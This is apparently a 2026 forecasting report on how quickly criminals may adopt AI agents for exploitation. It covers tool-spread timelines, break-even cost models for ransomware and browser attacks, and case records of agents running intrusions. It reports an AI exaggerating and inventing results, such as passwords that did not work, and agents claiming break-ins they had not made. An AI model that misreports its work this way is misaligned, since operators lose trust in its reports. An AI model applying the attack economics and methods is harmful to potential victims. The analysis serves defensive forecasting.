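| Tool | First restricted use | Release or leak | First criminal use | Wide criminal use | Lag from release to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | None | October 2003 | By November 2008 | By November 2008 | Up to 5 years |
| Blackhole exploit kit | None | 2010 | 2010 | By 2012 | Up to 2 years |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012, paying testers | 2012 on sale; March 2020 cracked | By 2016 | 2019 to 2020 | 7 to 8 years from first sale; up to 9 months from the crack |
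| Ransomware as a service | 2013 (CryptoLocker) | May 2015 (Tox) | 2013 | 2016 (Cerber) | About a year |
| Mirai | August 2016 | 30 September 2016 | By September 2016 | 21 October to 26 November 2016 | 3 to 8 weeks |
| EternalBlue | Before 2017 | 14 April 2017 | 24 April to 2 May 2017 | By 12 May 2017 | Up to 4 weeks |
| EsteemAudit | Before 2017 | 14 April 2017 | – | None | No wide use |
| BlueKeep exploit | None | September 2019 | About November 2019 | None | No wide use |
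| Coruna | February 2025 | None before criminals had it | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2025 | About 10 months from first known use |
| DarkSword | November 2025 | Late March 2026 | By about May 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |

### What set the pace

The tools that spread fastest needed almost no preparation. An iVerify researcher quoted by 9to5Mac said anyone could put the leaked DarkSword files on a server "in a couple minutes to hours", with no knowledge of iPhones. Cobalt Strike is useful only to attackers who have already broken in and know what to do next, which helps explain why skilled groups dominated its early use. The BlueKeep exploit was free, but its crashes made it a poor tool.

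Thieves also need a way to turn access into money. Coruna's criminal users added a program that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. MoldyRoost went further and built accounting software that credits every stolen wallet to the advertising channel that brought in the victim. MoldyRoost used other people's exploits and did the work of finding victims and collecting the money. Attackers would still have to do both jobs if an AI agent made exploits cheaper to write.

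None of these criminals needed a zero-day. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry struck. Coruna's exploits worked only on iPhone system versions up to one from December 2023, yet criminals were still making money with them two years later. When DarkSword leaked, up to a quarter of iPhones still ran the generation of software it attacked, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. A forecaster who watches only for attacks on fully updated software could therefore miss the start of wide use by a year or more.

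Police and companies can slow a tool down, though usually after it has spread. Blackhole faded soon after Russian police arrested its creator in October 2013. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, has worked with Microsoft since 2023 to remove illegal copies. In a police operation in July 2024, internet companies took down 593 of the 690 server addresses that investigators had flagged. Fortra says the number of illegal copies it sees in use fell by 80% in two years. Fortra is assessing its own campaign, but even if the figure is right, the decline began about three years after Cobalt Strike had become standard equipment for ransomware gangs.

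Pressure on a tool's author can also make the tool spread faster. Mirai's author cited growing attention from the security industry as the reason for publishing the code. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) points out that criminals often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they aren't the only people who have it.

### Where an AI agent differs

Earlier tools carried fixed exploits, which lose value as owners update or clean their machines. Mirai's infections peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Infections halved roughly every five weeks over that period, although competition between operators and police attention may have contributed to the decline.

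Criminals can keep a kit useful only by adding exploits. MoldyRoost's software chooses among four kits according to the version of the visitor's iPhone system, and its code includes a comment that one of them "fills post-Coruna gap". The copy that Roshan and Stein found lacked the files for that kit and for an attack on a much newer version, so it is unclear whether either works. An agent that can turn each new fix into an exploit would give such an operation the steady supply of exploits it lacks. The earlier cases may therefore help predict how soon wide use begins but be a poor guide to how long it lasts.

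An agent is also harder to copy than a kit. DarkSword's exploit is finished, so a second user pays for little more than a web server. Someone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 still needs a harness and has to pay for computing, which came to about $1,000 for each Firefox release in Ament and colleagues' test. In this respect, published weights are more like Metasploit in 2003 than like DarkSword.

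This obstacle matters less if one group runs the agent and rents out the results. Suppose a seller spends $1,000 a week on an exploit for the newest Firefox and has 20 subscribers. Each subscriber's share of the cost is $50. Cheaper computing alone would take about two years to reduce the cost that much. Like Blackhole's customers, the subscribers only need to be able to use a kit, so they don't need a harness or skill with agents. But 20 groups attacking at once would attract attention sooner than one, and Mozilla might fix the flaw before the week is over.

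Police would have less to seize than they do with illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, which depend on servers that investigators can find and shut down, because downloaded weights can run on a private machine. Investigators could still go after the attackers' other servers, the sellers and the stolen money. Arresting the agent's author would achieve less than it did with Blackhole, because the remaining users could ask the agent for new exploits.

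### A range for the lag

The three leaked tools that worked out of the box (Mirai, EternalBlue and DarkSword) took between three weeks and four months to reach wide criminal use. The tools that criminals had to learn, rent or build a business around mostly took one to eight years, and two exploits never reached wide criminal use.

Even the fast group says less than its narrow range suggests. If past lags and the next one come from the same population, each of the possible rankings is equally likely, which gives a simple rule for *n* past cases:

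> Chance that the next lag falls between the shortest and the longest = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With three cases, the next lag has a 2/4, or 50%, chance of falling between three weeks and four months, a 25% chance of being shorter and a 25% chance of being longer. The chance of a longer lag is probably higher than 25%, because these leaks became well known through criminals using them so quickly, and nobody keeps a list of the tools that criminals ignored.

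The dates are also imprecise because they record when researchers noticed something, and a quiet attacker may have started months earlier. Ten cases from more than twenty years can't show whether tools now spread faster, though DarkSword suggests that even phone exploits can spread within months once they are public.

A forecast of how quickly autonomous exploitation will spread should count from the release of a package that a novice can use, with a working harness and an affordable model, or from when a seller begins renting out an agent's exploits. A reasonable range from that point is one to 12 months, with the first four months the most likely. The upper end allows for the time that ransomware services took to find customers.

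If only the weights are public, the range should be wider, from one month to two years. Two years matches the upper limit for Blackhole. Cobalt Strike's eight years would be too long, because an agent can do much of the work that Cobalt Strike users had to learn, and the PaperCut attacker already had a working set of agents in August 2026. Counting from the end of that month, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, the wider range runs from the end of September 2026 to the end of August 2028.

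Both ranges are judgements based on a handful of cases, and they deserve less weight than direct evidence of what criminals are doing with agents. They are most useful for questioning extreme forecasts. A forecast that criminals will adopt a packaged agent within days, or ignore it for five years, needs a specific reason why this tool would differ from nearly all earlier ones, such as a shortage of unpatched targets or an exploit that keeps crashing its targets.

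## Working out when an attack pays for an ordinary attacker

Criminals may ignore a tool that is cheap, public and easy to use if it earns them nothing. An ordinary attacker who wants a profit has to cover the cost of the exploit and of everything else in the attack. With *n* targets, the attack pays when:

> n × s × R > C + n × d + L

Here *s* is the share of targets that end up yielding money, and *R* is what the attacker keeps from each of those. *C* is the cost of the exploit, *d* is the cost of attacking one target, and *L* covers other costs, such as hosting and the risk of arrest. Rearranging gives the number of targets needed to break even:

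> n > (C + L)/(s × R − d)

If *s* × *R* is less than *d*, each extra target adds to the loss, and the attack is unprofitable even if the exploit is free.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, uses a similar condition, that the average gain must exceed the cost, including failed attacks, the search for victims and the work of turning access into money. He considers that last step much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password also needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers.

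### What victims pay

Ransomware has some of the best records of criminal revenue, but they differ widely because each source covers different victims. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports results from the analysis firm Chainalysis, which follows payments on blockchains. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) relies on reports that financial institutions file with the US Treasury and includes some attempted payments.

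Coveware helps companies respond to extortion and publishes figures from its own cases. Coveware's figures in the table come from its *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (Veeam owns Coveware) and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Sophos (2026) commissioned a survey of 2,158 security and IT leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack.

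| Source | Period | Median payment | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, Phobos group only | 2022 to 2024 | $32,500 | – |
| The Record (Chainalysis) | 2025 | $59,565 | 28% |
| FinCEN, all groups | 2024 | $155,257 | – |
| Coveware | July to September 2025 | $140,000 | 23% |
| Veeam | October to December 2025 | $325,000 | 20% |
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | $150,000 | A record low; 15% for data theft alone |
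| Sophos | Survey, early 2026 | $769,000 | – |

The Phobos figure is a cautious choice for attacks on small firms because it is the lowest median among the ten groups with the most reported incidents.

Strictly, *R* is an average, but a few very large payments can distort it. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's average ransom payment was $1.88 million, more than 12 times the median, mainly because one group extorted large sums from law firms. An attacker who collects two ransoms a year should expect payments closer to the median.

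### The costs besides the exploit

Attackers can buy their way into a network from an access broker, a criminal who breaks in and sells the entry to others. According to The Record, the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because sellers flooded the market with cheap access of limited use. The training organisation SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers that year and $820 million in ransoms, so brokers received less than 2% as much as the extortionists. Many attackers break in without a broker, but entry appears to be a small expense for extortionists.

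Entry to a well-defended organisation can cost far more. Coveware says a member of the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom for access through a work computer. On a $150,000 ransom, that would be $22,500, owed only if the victim paid.

Gangs also pay for data storage, staff who harass victims by phone, and websites where they publish stolen files. These sites need hosting companies that ignore complaints. The United States and European governments have sanctioned or charged people behind several such companies and money-laundering services, which probably makes the remaining ones more expensive. An ordinary attacker might keep half of each ransom after paying for laundering and a rented ransomware program, though this figure is an assumption.

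The risk of arrest is harder to price. Suppose an attacker values a year of freedom at $60,000 and thinks a campaign carries a 1% chance of five years in prison. The expected cost is $3,000 per campaign, which is more than many of the exploits priced earlier cost. An attacker in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes might put this cost close to zero.

### Two hundred small firms

Suppose a lone professional attacks 200 small firms that use the same office program. One firm in ten hasn't installed a fix, so the exploit works on 20. The attacker gets as far as a ransom demand at ten of those, and two pay, which matches Veeam's 20%. The success share *s* is therefore 1%. If each payer sends the Phobos median of $32,500 and the attacker keeps half, *R* is $16,250 and the attacker's total revenue from the two is $32,500.

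The exploit costs $2,000, about as much as one of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits. Each break-in takes ten hours of work at $60 an hour. All 20 break-ins therefore cost $12,000, which makes *d* $60 per target. Other costs are $5,000, with $2,000 for hosting and tools and $3,000 for the risk of arrest. The expected profit is $13,500, with a 13% chance that nobody pays.

| Change to the example | Expected profit |
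|---|---|
| None | $13,500 |
| The exploit costs $20,000 | −$4,500 |
| The exploit is free | $15,500 |
| Half as many firms pay | −$2,750 |
| The work after each break-in costs 90% less | $24,300 |

An exploit price of $20,000 is enough to prevent the attack. At $2,000, the share of firms that pay matters much more than the exploit's price, and a free exploit would raise profit by only 15%. An attacker who does all the work alone needs $4,000 in cash, well within a lone professional's $10,000 budget, but has to spend five weeks on it.

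### One week of a browser exploit

An exploit for the newest Firefox has different economics. The targets are visitors to a web page, and the attacker may have only a week before Mozilla's next release. Suppose one visitor in 50 uses that version and bringing each visitor to the page costs one cent.

An attacker can make money by selling control of the infected computers. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand computers in developed countries. Even at the higher price, the average visitor earns the attacker only 0.36 cents, which is less than it costs to attract that visitor, so the attack loses money even if the exploit is free. These prices are more than a decade old, but they would have to nearly triple to cover the cost of attracting visitors.

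Theft can pay better. Suppose one in 1,000 of the computers leads to a theft worth $2,000 after laundering. The average visitor is then worth four cents, or three after subtracting the cost of attracting them. If other costs are $500 and we ignore the risk of arrest, an attacker with a $1,000 exploit needs 50,000 visitors to break even. A Firefox exploit costs nearly $18,000 when six of them share the set-up cost, and at that price the attacker needs more than 600,000 visitors. If the exploit costs $50, the attacker needs about 18,000.

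The price of the exploit and the number of people the attacker can reach in a week therefore matter much more here than in the attack on small firms. The attacker also has to pay for a new exploit after the next release, whereas the one for the office program may work for months.

### When a stolen password will do

When buying access to a network costs $439, a $2,000 exploit is cheaper only if it opens at least five networks. The most an exploit can save is $439 per break-in, and only if the exploit is free.

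The saving from cheaper exploits matters most against small victims. If one break-in in ten leads to a payment and the attacker keeps half of it, a break-in at a company that would pay $150,000 earns $7,500 on average, and the saving equals 6% of that. At a company that would pay $32,500, the average is $1,625 and the saving equals 27%.

Coveware's cases fit this pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers got in mainly through phishing, deception and stolen logins, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities declined. One group phoned employees while posing as technical support and sent people into law offices to get at the computers. Smaller companies were more likely to be breached through unpatched flaws and compromised remote access. When attackers in Coveware's cases did use exploits in late 2025, they mostly relied on well-known flaws and so didn't need a zero-day. In Infosecurity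 Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, Chainalysis also calls ransomware groups "highly opportunistic" because they exploit exposed services, badly configured systems and newly announced flaws as they appear.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why so many possible attacks never happen. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who targets a million people has to profit overall, and the money from the few easy victims may not cover the cost of attacking the rest.

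*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) applies similar reasoning to when attackers write new exploits. Writing an exploit has a high fixed cost and reusing an old one costs very little, so a profit-seeking attacker waits until patching has made the old exploit unprofitable. A second exploit for the same version of a program gains the attacker almost nothing, because it works on the same machines.

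Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attack signatures that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. For about 800 days after an attack, attackers who returned to a machine were more likely to reuse the old vulnerability than to try a new one. Earlier research they cite found that mass attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities.

The data are from 2013 or earlier, and the model depends most on new exploits being expensive, which AI is changing. In the small-firm example, each additional break-in earns about $1,000 after the attacker's labour, so a new exploit that opens just one more firm is worth making for $200 but not for $2,000. Allodi and colleagues note that if the cost falls to zero, their model again allows an "all-powerful" attacker who can use any flaw at any time. Attackers should therefore replace their exploits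 sooner as the cost falls, provided they have time to deal with the extra victims.

### Small victims and obscure software

Until now, high costs have protected many potential victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that effort spent on a single victim pays only if that victim is worth far more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, which is why most people are never individually targeted.

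An exploit costs about the same to write whether a program has ten users or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents remove the protection this gives obscure programs. If an agent can write exploits cheaply and try thousands of targets, attacking obscure programs could be profitable even at a very low success rate.

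The small-firm example supports this up to a point. Suppose a niche program has a flaw that its maker hasn't fixed, so the exploit works against every firm that uses the program. Each firm is worth $1,025 on average after labour. To break even, the attacker needs 25 firms if the exploit costs $20,000, seven if it costs $2,000, and five if it is free. Most of the change comes from the first price cut, because after it the $5,000 of other costs exceeds the price of the exploit. An attack on seven firms also has a 48% chance that nobody pays.

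With cheaper agents, attackers could also choose their victims less carefully. In one of Herley's examples, only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker therefore has to look for signs that are 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. If each attack cost a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the signs would only have to be five times more common among good targets.

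For small victims, the cost of labour matters more than the cost of the exploit. If each break-in takes $600 of work, one victim in ten pays, and the attacker keeps half of each ransom, the ransom has to be at least $12,000 to cover the labour alone. If agents did 90% of the work, a ransom of $1,200 would cover the remaining labour.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that used a language model to run an extortion attack after the break-in. Each run cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, and they conclude that victims once too small to bother with could become profitable. The test left out the break-in, negotiation and payment, so the $0.70 covers only part of the work that takes the attacker ten hours.

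The ransomware market gives this argument mixed support. According to The Record, the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025 as more gangs went after larger victims. Coveware also expected falling profits to push gangs towards big companies. But it found that the ransomware group Akira did well from cheap attacks on mid-sized companies, which paid more often than large ones. Companies with 11 to 100 employees made up 18% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, so gangs already attack small firms. The argument is stronger for obscure software, where the cost of writing an exploit is more likely to have kept attackers away.

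### Agents along the whole criminal chain

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the debate focuses too much on zero-days, because most cybercrime isn't held back by any single task. An agent running on a private machine could help an attacker break into a network, move through it, write malware and hold long conversations with scam victims. It also leaves no record with an AI company. Saxe believes the risk of leaving such a record had discouraged criminals from using the best models.

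In the break-even condition, such an agent reduces *d* and part of *L* as well as *C*. In the small-firm example, an agent that did 90% of the work after each break-in would raise the expected profit by over five times as much as a free exploit would. It would also cut the attacker's five weeks of work to half a week, leaving time to attack many more firms.

Saxe offers reasoning rather than measurements, and a 90% saving is probably optimistic for the cheaper models. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers had to step in most often during the stage after the first break-in. The attacker would still need someone to launder the money.

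Attackers may also run agents on stolen computing power and pay almost nothing for it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested this on an isolated network of 33 machines with planted flaws. Their program used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. In seven-day runs, it took over an average of 23 machines without human help. They conclude that each additional victim would add nothing to the attacker's computing costs, so one program could attack many targets and still adapt to each.

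Free computing doesn't make the whole attack free. In the small-firm example, it would save at most the $2,000 cost of the exploit, because the attacker would still have to pay for labour and hosting and risk arrest. Herley similarly argues that if earlier scams had cost nothing, as they seemed to, criminals would have attacked everyone all the time.

### Faster fixes and slow installation

Defenders raise the cost of an exploit when they remove flaws before attackers find them. If they fixed half the flaws an agent could use in a program, the agent might need about twice as many attempts per exploit.

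Frequent updates also make each exploit less valuable. A $1,000 Firefox exploit that lasts a week costs the attacker $143 for each day of use. Other software can stay vulnerable for much longer. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which it could take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to get a fix. Their model assumes that the number still vulnerable falls by a constant proportion each day:

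> Vulnerable machines after t days = N × e^(−λt)

*N* is the number of vulnerable machines at the start and *λ* is the rate of patching. If 90% are patched after 180 days, half are still vulnerable after 54 days, and the average machine stays vulnerable for 78 days. Spread over those 78 days, the same $1,000 exploit costs only $13 a day.

A published fix can make it cheaper to attack the machines that haven't installed it. Suppose 1,000 firms use a program with an unknown flaw that would cost $20,000 to find. A lone professional with $10,000 can't afford the search. Once the program's maker publishes a fix, the attacker can study it and build an exploit for $2,000. Given the earlier costs, the attack pays as long as at least seven firms remain unpatched. At the rate above, it would stop paying after about 13 months.

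Releasing a fix therefore protects firms that install it before attackers have a working exploit, but it can put slower firms in more danger. AI widens this difference by shortening the time from fix to exploit. Guan and colleagues' program used published notices to exploit three flaws that were announced after its model's training had ended.

Saxe points out that defenders have fixed the flaws found by the best models far faster than attackers have exploited new zero-days. In a September 2026 post, the blogger jyn argues that attackers are improving faster than defenders. They are partly describing different steps, since Saxe is writing about repairing flaws and jyn expects the main delay to be in installing the repairs. Critical systems may need a site visit or an update planned carefully to avoid an interruption. Saxe's optimism fits browsers better because they update themselves, while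 jyn's warning applies more to office servers and industrial equipment.

Some devices never get a fix because their makers have stopped supporting them or nobody is responsible for updating them. For these, *λ* is zero, and an exploit keeps working until the owner replaces or disconnects the device. When defenders get better at finding flaws, these devices can become less safe if a fix for the current version reveals a flaw that the old one shares. An attacker can spread the cost of one exploit over years of use, so attacks on such devices can become profitable long before attacks on an up-to-date browser do.

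## Checking the forecast against recorded attacks

If the costs estimated so far are roughly right, ordinary attackers should already be using AI agents against websites and neglected servers, but should rarely get into a fully updated phone or Chrome browser. We can check this prediction against recorded attacks. An attack is stronger evidence if the AI built the exploit or ran most of the intrusion than if it only gave advice or operated existing tools. It also matters who directed the AI, because a success by a state's spies doesn't show what a person with $10,000 can do.

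### Spies went first

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

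The campaign was not fully autonomous, because a person had to approve each attack. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic's description of the AI's role is fairly reliable because the company could see the group's use of Claude directly, but the percentage is its own estimate.

In July 2026, hackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (Ynetnews, 2026), a Reuters report, gives two accounts of the attack. Dream, an Israeli security company, said in August that a team of agents had worked for four days, collecting scores of passwords and stealing personnel records from the justice ministry. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack from overseas but described manual work combined with help from AI agents.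 According to Tom's Hardware, Dream also claimed this was the first time an AI had carried out a whole attack by itself. Tom's Hardware says the hackers are suspected of links to China, which the ministry did not mention.

The ministry's version is safer to use in a forecast. Dream says it recovered the agents' complete workspace, which would be good evidence of what the agents did, but it declined to share the data with Reuters. Even a complete workspace may not show what people did elsewhere.

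### Criminals and lone operators

In May 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reported the first criminal zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed AI had helped to develop. According to Google, a criminal group planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, and discovering the exploit may have prevented this. The Next Web adds that the group had a record of mass exploitation, so its members were not beginners gaining a new ability.

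The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more autonomous system. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google found a program called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. The program compared popular web applications before and after each security fix, wrote exploits for the flaws it identified, and ran them without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

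The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't prove that the automatic exploits worked, because the operator also had tools for guessing passwords and may have used those instead. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not say how many attacks succeeded. The evidence also doesn't show how skilled the operator was.

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes attacks that Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched as they happened. He had found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for coordinating AI agents, that criminals were using. One Chinese-speaking hacker started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites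 and had succeeded with those of over 100 companies. Fagerland estimates that the tokens cost $5,000, or about $50 per company breached.

These figures imply a success rate of about 8% and a cost of about $4 per website tried. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours of agents' time in three weeks. Nineteen people working 40-hour weeks would put in about the same time, although an expert might need fewer hours per site.

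This is the closest recorded match to the event in the forecast. A lone professional could afford it, the agents worked almost unsupervised, and the victims were real. The number of successful break-ins is less certain, because agents can report successes they haven't had. SharkNinja and two smaller companies acknowledged break-ins to Reuters, Deere said it had taken remedial action, and Cummins said it was investigating. Even if half of the reported successes were false, each real one would have cost only $100.

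The harm is harder to judge because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and SharkNinja said its affected site held only product support information. The hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so the case doesn't show what open-weight models could have done alone.

Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes this campaign as part of a wider wave. She also reports an attack that month on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. It affected 1.4% of the platform's users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder said the attack had continued nonstop for 48 hours. Forlini bases the claim of a wave on such cases and on experts' impressions, not on a count of attacks.

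According to Claims Journal, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In September the firm described agent-driven attacks on 25 companies in which thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked 42 European political organisations and media targets and got into at least 14. Claude helped the activist exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the exploit they built worked on at least four websites. The activist ran the campaign on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the tokens.

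Anthropic says none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique. This doesn't rule out zero-days, since a new flaw can be of a familiar kind, as the activist's probably was.

The table sorts the main cases, including the August attack on PaperCut's print-management software. The confidence ratings are judgements based on how directly the investigators saw what the AI did and whether anyone else confirmed the result.

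| Attack | Who directed it | What the AI did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, September 2025 (Anthropic) | State group | Most of the intrusion, with human approval | High for the AI's role |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 (Ynetnews) | Unconfirmed; suspected link to China | At least part of the intrusion | High that agents took part, low that they worked alone |
| Planned mass attack, reported in May 2026 (Google) | Organised criminals | Helped build a zero-day exploit | Moderate |
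| Political organisations, spring 2026 (Anthropic) | Individual | Helped build an exploit and ran parts of the attack | High for the AI's role, low for the attacker's original skill |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | Probably one Russian-speaking operator | Built and ran exploits | High for the break-ins, low for full autonomy |
| 1,200 websites, September and October 2026 (Claims Journal) | Apparently an individual | The whole intrusion | High for autonomy, moderate for the number of victims |
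| exploit_agent, reported in November 2026 (Riley) | Unknown | Built and ran exploits | High for autonomy, low for the results |
| OpenCode, October 2026 (Forlini) | Unknown | Reportedly ran the attack | Low for the AI's role |

The cases fit the first half of the prediction. Agents are breaking into websites and office servers, and at least one campaign cost only a few thousand dollars. None of the cases is a confirmed AI-built attack on a current browser or phone.

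### Looking for an unskilled attacker

Individual cases attract attention because they are unusual, so a larger sample is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the users asked Claude to help develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

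Anthropic gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and how much harm could result. The share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations, whereas earlier requests had mostly been about preparation. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

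Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score and accounts for about 8% of its variation. This suggests that less-skilled people now attempt many of the same things as experts. It doesn't show that they succeed, because the score measures how worrying the use of AI was and doesn't predict whether an attack would work. The sample also omits people who escaped detection or used other companies' models, as well as accounts for which Anthropic lacked enough detail.

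None of the cases above clearly shows one person with little training using AI to build an exploit and break into a real victim's system. The French-speaking activist worked alone but built a custom scanning tool, and it is unclear how much the activist could have done without AI. Anthropic describes another group that included two undergraduates and whose agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. However, the students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

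The hacker behind the 1,200-website campaign may be the best candidate for an ordinary attacker. The hacker's instructions were short, and the hacker left the control program open to anyone on the internet. But the instructions also listed preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge.

Investigators can usually see an attacker's servers and tools but not how much training the attacker has had. AI makes skill harder to judge because an unskilled person's agent can produce work that looks expert. The first clear case of an unskilled attacker succeeding with AI may therefore come from an arrest and trial, long after the attack. The lack of such a case so far is only weak evidence that unskilled people aren't succeeding.

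### Flaws, days and victims

Statistics on software flaws can rise sharply without any change in the number of people harmed. A simple calculation shows why:

> Victims = flaws disclosed × share exploited × victims per exploited flaw

Suppose researchers disclose 10,000 flaws in a year, attackers exploit 1% of them, and each exploited flaw has 200 victims, for a total of 20,000 victims. The next year, AI helps defenders find 30,000 flaws, but attackers still have time to exploit only 100, so the number of victims stays the same. It would rise if AI agents also gave attackers time to exploit more flaws or to reach more victims with each.

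Discovery has certainly increased, as Epoch AI's comparison of 21 organisations showed, but that comparison counted flaws found, not people harmed.

*GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began using a flaw in GitLab, a program for managing code, a day after its disclosure. According to Riley, researchers used language models to build working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure, and the large AI-assisted campaign followed on the fourth day. Someone had already exploited the same flaws as zero-days in late August, which would explain why some accounts call PaperCut a zero-day attack and others say the flaws were public.

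A few fast attacks don't establish a trend, and the average delay between disclosure and attack can also be misleading. Any delay recorded by 5 December 2026 for a flaw disclosed on 1 October is at most 65 days, while the delay for a flaw disclosed a year earlier could be more than 400. Attacks on recent flaws will therefore seem faster even if nothing has changed. A forecaster can avoid this by comparing the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a fixed period after disclosure, such as seven days, and by allowing the same amount of time for reports to arrive for each group of flaws.

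The evidence on zero-days is mixed. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026), a security specialist, wrote on 16 September that he had seen no increase in their use and little evidence that attackers routinely created them with AI, though this was his impression rather than a count. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, agrees that attackers mostly go after known flaws that victims haven't fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale", according to Matthews. Google's analysts think attackers may find these flaws, called N-days, more efficient to exploit because a published fix gives a model a limited amount of code to study.

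Incident counts depend on how an incident is defined. The 1,200-website campaign could add one to a count of campaigns or more than 100 to a count of victims. A victim might lose anything from a few public support pages to a large ransom. Attacks and losses can also move in opposite directions, as in Chainalysis's ransomware figures for 2025, where attacks rose by 50% while payments fell by 8%.

### The October disclosures

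So many severe flaws became public in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws from about a week. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a leak revealed the flaws before fixes were ready, which led to an emergency release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install the emergency release.

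Attackers did use these flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and says that mass activity began soon after the fixes. By 28 October the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had confirmed attacks on both flaws. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel, who calls this "by far the highest quality confirmation" of the attacks. It came 11 days after the first attempts, which shows that good evidence can be slow to arrive even for a closely watched flaw.

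A flaw in a shared component can also spread to products whose owners don't know they contain it. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports attacks on security equipment that companies had left reachable from the internet. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the developers of Alpine Linux, an operating system, rebuilt their GitLab server after an attempted attack. They found that updating GitLab had not removed the flaw, which was in another component, so a survey of GitLab versions would have counted the server as safe.

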